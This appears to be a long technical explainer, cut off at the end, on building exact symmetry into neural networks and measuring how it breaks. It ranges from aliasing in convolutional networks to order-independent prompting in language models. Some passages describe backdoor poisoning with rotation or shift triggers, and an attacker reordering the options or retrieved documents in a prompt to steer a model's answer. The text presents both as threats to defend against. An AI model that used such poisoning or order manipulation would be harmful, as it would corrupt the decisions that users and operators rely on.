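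The simplest fix is to stop subsampling. Azulay and Weiss built a network without subsampling for CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide, and it was perfectly invariant, with about the same accuracy as its ordinary counterpart. For larger images, this approach requires too much computation.

### Blurring the map or choosing the grid

Zhang's remedy is to blur the values between the two steps of pooling. If each value in 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, keeping every second value gives either 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. The two rows now have the same average and are closer together than they were without the blur.

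Zhang measured the effect by consistency, the share of images that receive the same label at two random shifts. On CIFAR-10, a blur over five positions raised consistency from 88.1% to 96.3% for a network trained without shifted images. On ImageNet, the same blur raised the consistency of the widely used ResNet-50 by 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur. Zhang had not expected this, because blurring removes detail.

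Blurring cannot fully remove the effect of a shift, because many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a network subtracts 0.75 from both blurred rows and applies ReLU, the first becomes 0 0.25 0 0.25 and the second 0 0 0 0, so their averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss make this argument with a similar example. When they tested Zhang's networks on small images with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels.

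*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) takes a different approach, called adaptive polyphase sampling. Shifting the input does not change the set of rows that subsampling could return. In the example, these are 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, whether or not the input is shifted. The layer therefore computes all the candidates and keeps the one with the largest norm, here 1 1 1 1. Halving an image in each direction gives four candidates. A whole-pixel shift of the input may shift the result but does not change its values, so ReLU acts on the same numbers.

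With this layer, ResNet-18 was 100% consistent on ImageNet, compared with 80.39% for the ordinary version, and its accuracy rose from 64.88% to 67.05%. On CIFAR-10, Chaman and Dokmanić found perfect consistency even before training, as expected of a property of the architecture. Consistency also remained perfect on upside-down images, which no network had seen, while a network without the layer that had been trained on shifted copies fell from 97.84% consistency to 84.94%.

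The exception is that the layer may choose differently after a shift if two candidates have equal norms. This happened for 2 of 50,000 ImageNet images in one version that also used blurring, and for 10 in another. When the norms are only nearly equal, a whole-pixel shift cannot switch the choice, because it only reorders the candidates. An attacker who alters pixel values could switch it with a small change, because choosing a grid moves the input to a standard pose, and that pose can jump suddenly.

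### Shifts that fall between pixels

A camera rarely moves by a whole number of pixels, and software that simulates a half-pixel shift has to interpolate. The crudest useful method is to average each pair of neighbouring pixels. Shifting the row 0 0 1 0 0 half a pixel to the right this way gives 0 0 0.5 0.5 0. Shifting it back gives 0 0.25 0.5 0.25 0, which is not the original row.

These interpolated shifts do not form a group, because one cannot undo them. A network exactly invariant to them would have to give the same output for a sharp row, the same row blurred once, the row blurred twice, and so on until only the average brightness was left. It could therefore distinguish rows only by their average brightness. For this reason, exact results about fractional shifts assume ideal interpolation, which fits the one smooth curve through the pixels that has no variation too fast for the grid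 to capture, and reads new values from that curve.

Under this assumption, *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) builds a network that is invariant to fractional shifts as well as whole ones. The difficulty is again the nonlinear function, because ReLU's sharp corner introduces arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can represent. A polynomial raises frequencies only by a limited factor. For example, squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, since cos²t = (1 + cos 2t)/2.

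Michaeli and colleagues apply polynomials of degree two in four steps. Let B be the highest frequency the original grid can represent.

1. Resample the map on a grid 1.5 times as fine, which can carry frequencies up to 1.5B.
2. Apply the polynomial, which creates frequencies up to 2B.
3. Remove every frequency above B.
4. Return to the original grid.

Frequencies between 1.5B and 2B alias in the second step, but they reappear between B and 1.5B, where the third step removes them. The network also blurs before each subsampling and rescales each map as a whole instead of pixel by pixel.

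Michaeli and colleagues tested a version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet. After a random half-pixel shift, the ordinary network kept the same label for 92.0% of images and one with adaptive sampling did so for 93.2%, so adaptive sampling hardly helps here, though it is nearly perfect for whole-pixel shifts. The alias-free network kept the same label for every image. Its accuracy on unshifted images was 81.04%, compared with 82.12% for the ordinary network, and it took 418 hours to train instead of 84. Michaeli and colleagues think that more efficient code could reduce the extra time considerably.

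### What happens at the edge of the picture

The perfect scores above are for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other. The networks' filters also wrap round the edges. A real camera movement brings new scenery into view and removes some of the old. Networks usually surround the image with zeros, which gives filters near the border information about their position. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that small differences at the border grow and spread inwards from layer to layer, even in a network that never subsamples. With zeros at the border and shifts made by cropping, the consistency of their CIFAR-10 networks fell from 100% to between 92.5% and 96.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for ordinary networks.

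Michaeli and colleagues moved the cropping window by up to 10 pixels in each direction and chose the worst position for each image. Their alias-free network beat the ordinary network by up to 2.9 points and the network with adaptive sampling by up to 2. No architecture can guarantee an unchanged answer when the window moves, because a large enough movement takes the object out of the frame. Circular shifts do describe some real cases exactly, such as an object moving across a uniform background or a panoramic camera turning on its axis.

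### A single row of pixels can break a rotation symmetry

Subsampling similarly damages the rotation symmetry of Cohen and Welling's group convolutions. Suppose a layer returns the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of the nine-pixel image x from the first section, moving two pixels at a time. Only one block fits, in the top-left corner. For x and its three rotated versions, the layer returns 5, 2, 3 and 3. It always starts at the top left, so rotating the image changes which pixels it ignores.

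Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive the condition for avoiding this. If the input is i pixels wide, the block is k pixels wide and the layer moves s pixels at a time, quarter-turns remain exact only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

which means that the blocks reach the far edge with nothing left over. For the example, 3 − 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. A 4 by 4 image would satisfy the condition. Every layer has to satisfy it, since one failure removes the guarantee for the whole network.

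Edixhoven and colleagues showed that the gap is real by training a small network to tell an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees, which an invariant network cannot do. The network's filters were three pixels wide and moved two pixels at a time. It learned to separate the two perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide, but could not when the image was 33 pixels wide.

They then compared networks that met the condition with networks that missed it, by changing only the input size. All were trained on the datasets' usual images and tested on all four orientations:

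| Dataset | Ordinary network | Condition missed | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.68% | 79.19% | 93.41% |
| ImageNet | 48.10% | 60.01% | 72.55% |

On upright images alone, the networks that met the condition scored exactly the same 93.41% and 72.55%, as the guarantee requires. Those that did not meet it scored 94.80% and 72.48%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the broken symmetry.

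Changing the input size adds almost no computation, but the size has to suit every layer. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead redesign the subsampling layer to be exactly equivariant to shifts, and extend the construction to other groups. Edixhoven and colleagues note that this approach takes additional computation.

Neither solution covers angles between the quarter-turns. A filter turned by 45 degrees doesn't line up with the pixel grid, so its values must be interpolated again, and turning a square image also leaves its corners empty. When Edixhoven and colleagues tested such angles, they blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing, so that the corners wouldn't lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the symmetry.

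### Rounding

Even with a correct design, computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Rotating an image can make a program add the same products in a different order, so its output can change slightly.

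There is little published evidence on this. In every layer of the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues, shifted and unshifted maps differed only by numerical error. In their network with adaptive sampling, about one in 50,000 whole-pixel shifts changed the label, which they also attribute to numerical accuracy. Errors this small can change a label only when two options almost tie, but an attacker who can also adjust pixels might look for such ties. None of these studies tested that attack.

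### Average error and worst-case error

The direct way to measure a broken symmetry is to compare the two sides of its definition. For an input x and a transformation g, the equivariance error is the size of

f(gx) − g f(x).

Edixhoven and colleagues compute the internal error layer by layer from the squared differences between the two maps. This error depends on the scale of the numbers, so doubling every value in a map doubles the error without making the symmetry any worse. Zhang avoids this with a distance that ignores overall scale, and Michaeli and colleagues divide each difference by the larger of the two values. By Michaeli's measure, a half-pixel shift changed the maps by more than 50% in every layer, both in the ordinary network and in the one with adaptive sampling. Yet both networks still gave the same label to over 90% of images. The internal error shows where a design fails,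 but it doesn't measure how many answers an attacker can change.

Consistency is a closer measure, but it still describes a random shift, and an attacker can choose the shift. Suppose an image can move to 100 positions and the network mislabels each image at exactly one of them. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy against someone who tries every position is zero. This search requires no knowledge of the network. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a person who moves around in front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

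Worst-case accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under every transformation in a stated set, is the measure that matches this attacker. Michaeli and colleagues tried 3,969 half-pixel and whole-pixel shifts of each image. The ordinary ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 82.12% on unshifted images to 73.65% in the worst case. The alias-free version was slightly less accurate on unshifted images, but its worst-case accuracy was 81.04%, more than seven points higher than the ordinary network's.

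More recent work extends these designs to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Moving the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces the cutting with a series of small convolutions, each followed by a filter that removes frequencies too high for the next grid, and leaves out position encodings. Its attention compares channels instead of positions, as ordinary attention does. A channel is one entry of every token's list of numbers, which forms a small map across the image. To compare two channels, the network multiplies their maps position by position and adds up the products. This total stays the same if both maps move together, so the weights the network uses to mix its channels do not depend on the shift.

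One source of aliasing remains. Polynomials lowered this network's accuracy too much, so Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard nonlinear function and surrounded it with finer sampling. They compared the result with XCiT, the transformer on which they based it, on ImageNet with circular shifts. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Accuracy, unshifted | Same label, random whole-pixel shift | Same label, random half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift |
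|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| with adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| with adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

A random shift changes about one label in six for the ordinary XCiT-Nano, while a search defeats more than a quarter of the images that it first labelled correctly. Average accuracy hides the problem almost completely. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, report that random circular shifts lowered the accuracy of their own XCiT-Nano only from 70.5% to 68.8%. Shifts that spoil some answers correct others, and the average cancels the two. An attacker keeps only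 the shifts that do harm. The alias-free version scored 70.6% with and without random shifts in the same test, but the paper acknowledges that it is only approximately equivariant. (A position signal that the paper adds during training and removes afterwards raised both figures to 71.1%.)

A worst-case accuracy figure depends on which transformations and images were tested. Adaptive sampling loses no accuracy on whole-pixel shifts. But when Michaeli and colleagues tested shifts by finer fractions of a pixel, ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling fell to 76.31%, below the ordinary network's 77.82%. As photographs were corrupted more heavily with noise, blur and similar effects, the share of accuracy that the networks without a fractional-shift guarantee lost to fractional shifts rose from 5% to as much as 23%.

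A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none exists, since it covers only the shifts and images tried. The orbit-based certificates described earlier need such a proof because they rely on exact invariance. The alias-free convolutional network is provably invariant to ideal circular shifts, apart from rounding. The alias-free transformer is only nearly invariant, so an orbit-based certificate would not be valid for it.

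## Can training break a built-in symmetry?

Training cannot break a symmetry if every number it can adjust leaves the symmetry intact. The smallest example is a layer with two inputs and two outputs, built so that swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. The layer multiplies its input (x₁, x₂) by a matrix of four weights:

```
W =  p  q
     r  s
```

Swapping the inputs and then applying W gives a first output of qx₁ + px₂. Applying W and then swapping gives a first output of rx₁ + sx₂. These agree for every input only if q = r and p = s, and the second outputs lead to the same condition. The layer therefore has two free numbers, a and b, and its matrix is

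W = aI + bP,

where I leaves the input as it is and P swaps its two entries.

Suppose a = 2 and b = −1, and a training example states that the input (1, 0) should give (3, 0). The layer gives (2, −1). The second input is zero, so only the two weights in the first column affect the error. If the four weights were separate, a training step (with squared error and a step size of 0.1) would change those two and leave the others alone. In the tied layer, the same step changes a and b, and with them all four entries:

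```
Separate weights      Tied weights
 2.2  −1.0             2.2  −0.8
−0.8   2.0            −0.8   2.2
```

One step on one example breaks the symmetry on the left. On the right, no step on any example can do so.

Larger layers work the same way. The designer finds a set of fixed matrices that each commute with every transformation in the group, as I and P do here, and training sets only the coefficient of each matrix in their sum. Any such sum also commutes with the group. The symmetry therefore survives false labels, fine-tuning of the same coefficients on new data, and the random noise that privacy-preserving training adds to gradients. Someone who supplies all the training data can still make the network give wrong answers. The argument does not cover an attacker who can replace the layers.

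### Rotation as a backdoor trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples with false labels to the training data. The trained network then behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. Most triggers are additions to a picture, such as a sticker or a small white square. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Just Rotate it* that rotation alone can serve as the trigger.

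They rotated a small share of the training images by a fixed angle and labelled them as another class. To keep black corners from acting as the trigger, they rotated a larger picture and then cropped it. They tested angles of 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees on traffic signs, faces and object detection, and poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of the data. The attacks succeeded at a high rate, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of a clean network. Physically rotating a real stop sign also triggered the backdoor. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) built similar backdoors from shifts as well as rotations.

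Wu and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the lack of rotation invariance in ordinary networks. A 90-degree trigger cannot work in a network invariant to quarter-turns, because the attacker needs one label for an image x and another for its rotated copy gx, and f(gx) = f(x) rules this out. A rotated stop sign labelled "speed limit" has the same effect on training as an upright one with that false label. If 1,000 stop signs have the right label and ten rotated ones have the wrong label, the ten false labels conflict with the 1,000 correct ones. With enough false labels the attacker could still lower accuracy, but it would fall on upright signs too, and an ordinary test would reveal it.

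The other three angles are not in this group, so they can still serve as triggers. A backdoor trained at 30 degrees would also work at 120, 210 and 300 degrees, because these differ from 30 by quarter-turns. Even at 90 degrees, the protection depends on an exact implementation. A 90-degree backdoor requires a network that can tell an image from its quarter-turn, and the network of Edixhoven and colleagues learned to do this with a 32-pixel image.

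Rotation symmetry does not protect against a backdoor triggered by a sticker. No rotation turns a clean image into the same image with a sticker on it, so training can teach the network to label the two differently. The invariance even widens the backdoor, because if an image with a sticker gets the attacker's label, so does every rotated copy.

The same division applies to point clouds. *Information Blackhole* (2026) sorts the early backdoors for point-cloud classifiers into those that insert clusters of points or small objects and those that rotate the cloud. Rotating a point cloud requires no interpolation, so a network that is exactly invariant to all rotations can't respond to a trigger that consists only of rotation. Some newer attacks place the trigger in local features such as curvature. Rotation doesn't change curvature, so a rotation-invariant network can still respond to these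 triggers.

Augmentation is a weaker remedy. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) notes that training on randomly rotated clouds can disrupt rotation triggers. Wu and colleagues found that rotating training images over a range of angles worked against triggers within that range but not outside it, where it sometimes made the network more vulnerable. Four standard backdoor defences did not help consistently either. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence has to be a transformation-invariant model, but warn that invariance to every rotation could lower accuracy on clean images.

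### Loosening the constraint during training

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose, because strict symmetry can make a network harder to train. In their 2026 paper on position signals, Michaeli and colleagues cite evidence that training can stall at weights from which an unconstrained network would escape. The data may also have the symmetry only approximately. A common remedy is to add an ordinary branch beside each equivariant layer, so that

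output = (equivariant layer)(x) + λ · (ordinary layer)(x).

For the two-input layer, the matrix becomes aI + bP + λD, where D can be any matrix. While λ is above zero, training can make all four entries different. If λ falls to zero by the end of training, the matrix is again aI + bP and the symmetry is exact. If the λD term remains in the finished network, the symmetry is no longer guaranteed.

Fine-tuning can cause the same loss by accident. If a program stores the tied layer as four separate numbers and someone fine-tunes all four, the matrix starts out symmetric, but one step can produce the lopsided matrix shown earlier. Freezing the original weights and training a small added matrix, a common way to save memory, has the same effect unless the added matrix also obeys the constraint. An accuracy test may not detect either change, so the equivariance error has to be measured again after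 fine-tuning.

Michaeli and colleagues propose a way to relax the constraint that needs less computation. They leave the layers unchanged and add a position signal to the input, like the position encodings of a language model. The signal stays fixed when the image moves, so the network as a whole is no longer equivariant. The only remaining symmetries are the transformations that leave the signal unchanged, which form its stabiliser. For example, if the same arrow is added to every point of a point cloud, rotations about that arrow are still symmetries. A signal that every rotation changes can remove the rotation symmetry completely. The signal's strength λ falls to zero during training, so the finished network has the original equivariant architecture.

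There is a bound on how far the relaxed network can depart from equivariance. Suppose that the transformations preserve distances and that each of the network's L layers magnifies distances by at most a factor M. For a signal p, the equivariance error is at most

2λMᴸ‖p‖.

This is because the signal that enters the network can differ by up to 2λ‖p‖ from the one that would have entered if it had moved with the input, and each layer can multiply that gap by up to M. If λ = 0.1, ‖p‖ = 1 and M = 1, the error is at most 0.2. If M = 2 and there are ten layers, the bound is about 205, which is useless as a guarantee. A deep network therefore needs λ to reach exactly zero.

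Michaeli and colleagues compared three versions of the smallest alias-free transformer on ImageNet. The strict version is very nearly, but not exactly, invariant to circular shifts.

| Version | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, random circular shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, with no position signal | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Signal faded out during training | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Signal kept in the finished network | 71.4% | 70.3% |

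The version that kept its signal scored highest on unshifted images and lowest on shifted ones. When an attacker chose the circular shift, it lost substantially more accuracy than the other two versions, and the version that had dropped the signal closely matched the strict one.

They also tested two more realistic attacks, moving the cropping window and shifting the image by a fraction of a pixel with simple interpolation. Neither belongs to the group of circular shifts, and the three versions differed much less under them. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the exact symmetry for a moving camera.

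Rotations of point clouds don't have this problem, and the results are clearer. VN-PointNet, a rotation-equivariant version of PointNet, classified 67.5% of randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects correctly after strict training and 79.6% after training with a temporary position signal. Temporary ordinary branches raised accuracy to 74.0%, but needed four and a half times as many weights during training and three and a half times as long per pass through the data. VN-DGCNN, which was already more accurate, gained no more than 0.3 points. Michaeli and colleagues then let an attacker try several random rotations of each object and keep the most damaging one. One trained VN-PointNet was consistently more robust with the position signal removed than with it left in, although accuracy in an ordinary test was almost the same either way.

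Removing the signal restores the symmetry immediately but can reduce accuracy. In one trial, where the signal stayed at full strength throughout training, VN-PointNet classified 35.6% of objects correctly with the signal and 4.5% without it. When training could also adjust the signal's scale, the figures were 79.8% and 79.7%, so the network had learned to classify objects without the signal.

The largest failure came from a permanent change. One version of Rapidash, another point-cloud network, also receives information about each object's orientation. It scored 88.0% on ModelNet40 in the dataset's usual orientation, against 83.7% for the strict version. When Michaeli and colleagues rotated the objects at random without updating this information, the orientation-aware version's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the strict version scored 83.6%. The original benchmark score did not show how much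 the network relied on the usual orientation.

### Symmetry learned from examples

A designer can also start with an ordinary network and try to teach it a symmetry, instead of relaxing a built-in one. In 2019 this approach appeared to work better than built-in symmetry. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) trained ordinary networks on transformed images and added to the training loss a penalty that grows with the difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its transformed copy.

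Their attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. The attack tried 775 combinations per image and counted the image as correct only if the network labelled every one correctly. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Transformations in training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Small shifts only | 92.1% | 9.5% |
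| Ordinary | Random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | Random rotations and shifts | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | Worst of ten random choices | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Equivariant | Small shifts only | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Equivariant | Standard training plus random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% |

The equivariant network was a group-convolutional design of the kind Cohen and Welling introduced, built for quarter-turns, reflections and shifts. Its group contains no nonzero rotation of 30 degrees or less, so the 16.9% figure doesn't contradict the invariance theorem. An attack limited to quarter-turns would have tested the theorem's guarantee.

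The experiment does show that a symmetry to quarter-turns does not make a network robust to small rotations unless training covers them. With random rotations in training and no penalty, the equivariant network beat the ordinary one by 13 points in the worst case, though it also had more layers. Adding the penalty improved the ordinary network by 15 points. Yang and colleagues left applying the penalty to the equivariant network for future work.

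The learned invariance was incomplete even in the best of these cases. An exactly invariant network would have equal values in the last two columns of the table. For the ordinary network with 77.5% worst-case accuracy, the values differ by 13 points, so it labelled about one image in eight correctly when the image was unaltered but incorrectly after some small transformation. A finer search over 7,500 transformations lowered the worst-case figures only slightly.

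Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training alone should produce invariance. If the network can represent every invariant function, any function that minimises the average worst-case loss must be invariant. If transforming an image also never changes the probabilities of its possible labels, this function minimises the ordinary loss too, so invariance need not reduce accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the penalised network with 92.7% worst-case accuracy was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the one trained without rotations (96.1% against 95.5%).

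These theorems concern the best possible function under unlimited data, but real training has limited data and may not reach the best weights. The gap disappears for simple models such as linear regression, where *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on all transformed copies of the data gives the same answer as imposing the invariance.

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why. If the data contain every pair in both orders with the same label, the weights (w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₁) fit equally well. Squared error is bowl-shaped in the weights, so the average of these two solutions, which gives both inputs the same weight, fits at least as well as either. A neural network's error is not bowl-shaped, and training may settle in one of two equally good asymmetric solutions that mirror each other.

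Later training can also undo a learned symmetry. Suppose the linear model has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1 and then trains on the input (1, 0) with label 2, without the swapped copy. Only w₁ changes, so the weights are no longer equal. A poisoned example works the same way, which is why a rotation can become a trigger in a network whose invariance comes from its data.

### When the data lack the symmetry

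Training cannot remove a built-in symmetry, so the choice of group matters more than it does for augmentation. The group can fail to match the data in two ways. The correct answer may change under the transformation, or it may stay the same while some versions of the input are much rarer than others. Lawrence and colleagues call this imbalance distributional symmetry breaking. For example, a coffee mug is a mug in any position, but most photographs show it upright.

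Their test for this mismatch randomly transforms half of the examples in a dataset and trains a small network to tell which ones were transformed. If all orientations are equally common, no network can do better than 50%. If the images are always upright and the transformations are quarter-turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the image unchanged and the network cannot detect those. Accuracy was 86.9% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It was 93.9% on ModelNet40 under arbitrary rotations and 98.3% on QM9, a collection of small molecules, so both are strongly aligned.

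An invariant network has to discard this alignment, which can lower its benchmark score. Lawrence and colleagues measured the effect on classification accuracy:

| Dataset | Network | Original orientation | Random orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary, no augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| MNIST | Equivariant | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 | Ordinary, no augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| ModelNet40 | Equivariant | 60.1% | 60.1% |

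(Lawrence and colleagues report one figure for each equivariant network, which applies to both columns because of the symmetry.) On ModelNet40, the equivariant network scores 18 points lower than the unaugmented network when objects are in their usual orientation. A network trained on rotated copies did little better than the equivariant one, at 62.0%. But anyone who can rotate the objects at random can reduce the unaugmented network's accuracy to 16.9%. Which network is preferable depends on whether the user expects rotated inputs, so accuracy on aligned test data is not enough to choose between them.

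An equivariant network can still outperform an ordinary one when the data are aligned. On QM7b, another molecular dataset with a strong alignment, the equivariant network had an error of 41 in predicting the dipole moment (the direction and strength of a molecule's charge imbalance), even on molecules in their original orientation. The ordinary network without augmentation had an error of 100. Lawrence and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between datasets.

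How much orientation reveals about the answer can vary between datasets. On ModelNet40, predicting the label from an estimate of orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy. Rotating the objects at random lowered this to 8.9%, so their original orientation contained some information about the class. On the QM9 properties tested, random rotation increased the error by only 2% to 5%.

The other explanation is that small parts of an object may point in all directions even if the whole does not. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into local fragments, their test could detect rotated fragments only 65.9% of the time. An equivariant network can reuse what it learns about a fragment wherever the fragment points. They present this explanation as plausible, not established.

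In their theory, augmentation can also raise the error even if the true answer is invariant. This happens in regression models with more weights than examples, when a feature that changes under the transformation correlates strongly with one that doesn't. Augmentation makes the changing feature useless, although that feature would have helped to predict the answer.

More data cannot help if the correct answer changes under a transformation to which the network is built to be invariant. For example, a linear model that is invariant to swapping its inputs can produce only multiples of x₁ + x₂, so no amount of training will teach it x₁ − x₂. Adly tested a mismatch of this kind on the ring of points described earlier, where the labels repeat n times around the circle. One network averaged its outputs over the correct angles, and another averaged over the same number of angles at 0.7 times the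 correct spacing. For n = 12, the network with the correct angles needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy, while an unconstrained network needed 6,400.

The evidence is weak for the claim in the abstract of Adly's paper that the wrong angles are worse than no constraint. By the central estimate, the ratio of the wrong-angle network's data requirement to the unconstrained network's grew by a factor of about 1.7 with each doubling of n, but the 95% confidence interval includes no difference. The evidence for a difference between the right and wrong angles is stronger because its interval excludes zero, although that interval does not account for variation between training runs.

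## Can a language model be made indifferent to the order of its inputs?

Two changes inside a language model make its answer independent of the order of chosen parts of its input, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Without these changes, the order often affects the answer. In an example from *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025), Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, correctly chose the best of three résumés in their original order but chose incorrectly when the order was reversed.

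A prompt can list the same three résumés in six orders. Someone who assembles the prompt can try all six and submit whichever gives the answer they want. Anyone who controls the order of the documents that a model reads before answering can do the same. Like the search over image shifts described earlier, this attack requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

### How often the answer changes

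In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same option in every rotation. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20.3% of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31.2% and Llama-3.1-8B on 54.7%. On school science questions, the rates ranged from 6.1% to 30.0%. Telling the models to reason before answering lowered GPT-4.1 mini's rate on MMLU by 7 points but made no clear difference to Llama's. All four are small models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest ones.

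A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so some changes in its answers may have nothing to do with order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit that covers options, retrieved passages and ranked documents, therefore includes a control that repeats the same order.

A model's sensitivity to order depends heavily on the number of options. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models, which read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. Programs use them to route customer requests or to choose an agent's next action. For a question with K options, they tried K orders and gave credit only if the model was right in all of them. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under this test when it sorted requests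 into 4 categories, but 44.2% with 151 categories. On a set of hard knowledge questions scored the same way, the ten models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy. The true worst-case accuracy can only be lower, because K orders are a small part of all possible orders.

### Two places where order enters

As the first section explained, order enters self-attention only through position encodings and the mask that hides later tokens, called the causal mask.

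A prompt might contain the question "Which is a fruit", followed by the options "apple", "red brick" and "old wooden chair", and then the word "Answer", after which the model responds. If each word is one token, the question fills positions 1 to 4. The table shows the positions of the remaining words for two of the six possible orders of the options, and its last column shows the numbering that treats the options as a set.

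| Tokens | Apple first, chair last | Chair first, apple last | As a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| red, brick | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 5, 6 |
| old, wooden, chair | 8, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Answer | 11 | 11 | 8 |

Moving "apple" from position 5 to position 10 changes its distance from the question, and in most current models the relevance score between two tokens depends on that distance. The causal mask also makes order matter, because the numbers computed for "apple" depend only on the question and itself when it comes first, but also on the chair and the brick when it comes last. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that the causal mask alone lets a model reconstruct the whole order.

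Correcting only the positions or only the attention mask can make a model more sensitive to order. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, using 75 questions with the options in 24 orders each. The unmodified model gave the same answer in every order for 49.3% of the questions. That share fell to 20.0% when each option was given the positions it would have in one fixed order, wherever it stood in the prompt. It was 26.7% when only the mask was fixed in the same way, and 96.0% when both were fixed.

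### Processing the options as a set

Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, changes both in a model that has already been trained. Markers in the prompt indicate where the set begins, where each new segment starts and where the set ends. The method then makes two changes:

1. It numbers the tokens of every segment from the same starting position, as in the last column of the table. Numbering resumes after the longest segment.
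2. It alters the mask so that a token in a segment can draw on the text before the set and on its own segment up to that point, but not on other segments. Tokens after the set can draw on all the segments.

The theorem states that reordering the segments does not change attention's output for any token. This holds because the output is a weighted sum over the tokens that the mask allows. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and each weight depends only on the contents and positions of the tokens involved. In the example, "red" always has position 5 and draws on the question and itself. "Answer" always draws on the same ten tokens, at the same positions, and on itself. Every later layer therefore starts from the same numbers. The model computes its response from the numbers at "Answer", so the response is the same for all six orders.

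The restriction has to hold in every layer, as *DeciForm* (2026) points out, and if two options tie exactly, their content must decide the winner, not their place in the list. Making only the last layers symmetric is not enough. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a decision model whose final layers treat all options alike, but whose earlier layers number them in sequence, so their order can still affect the decision.

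Blocking attention between segments also keeps each segment's words together, though the symmetry does not strictly require it. Suppose a set contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful". If every token could attend to every other, this would be the same input as "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because the segments share position numbers and "great" and "awful" are both third. Egressy and Stühmer use a similar pair of statements to justify the blocking.

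Blocking can reduce accuracy when the model has to read the segments together. In one test, Cheng and colleagues treated an image and the question about it as the two segments. They let each segment attend to all of the other and kept the usual mask within each, which preserves the symmetry. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on a set of questions about photographs from 56.5% to 79.9%.

### What the guarantee does to accuracy

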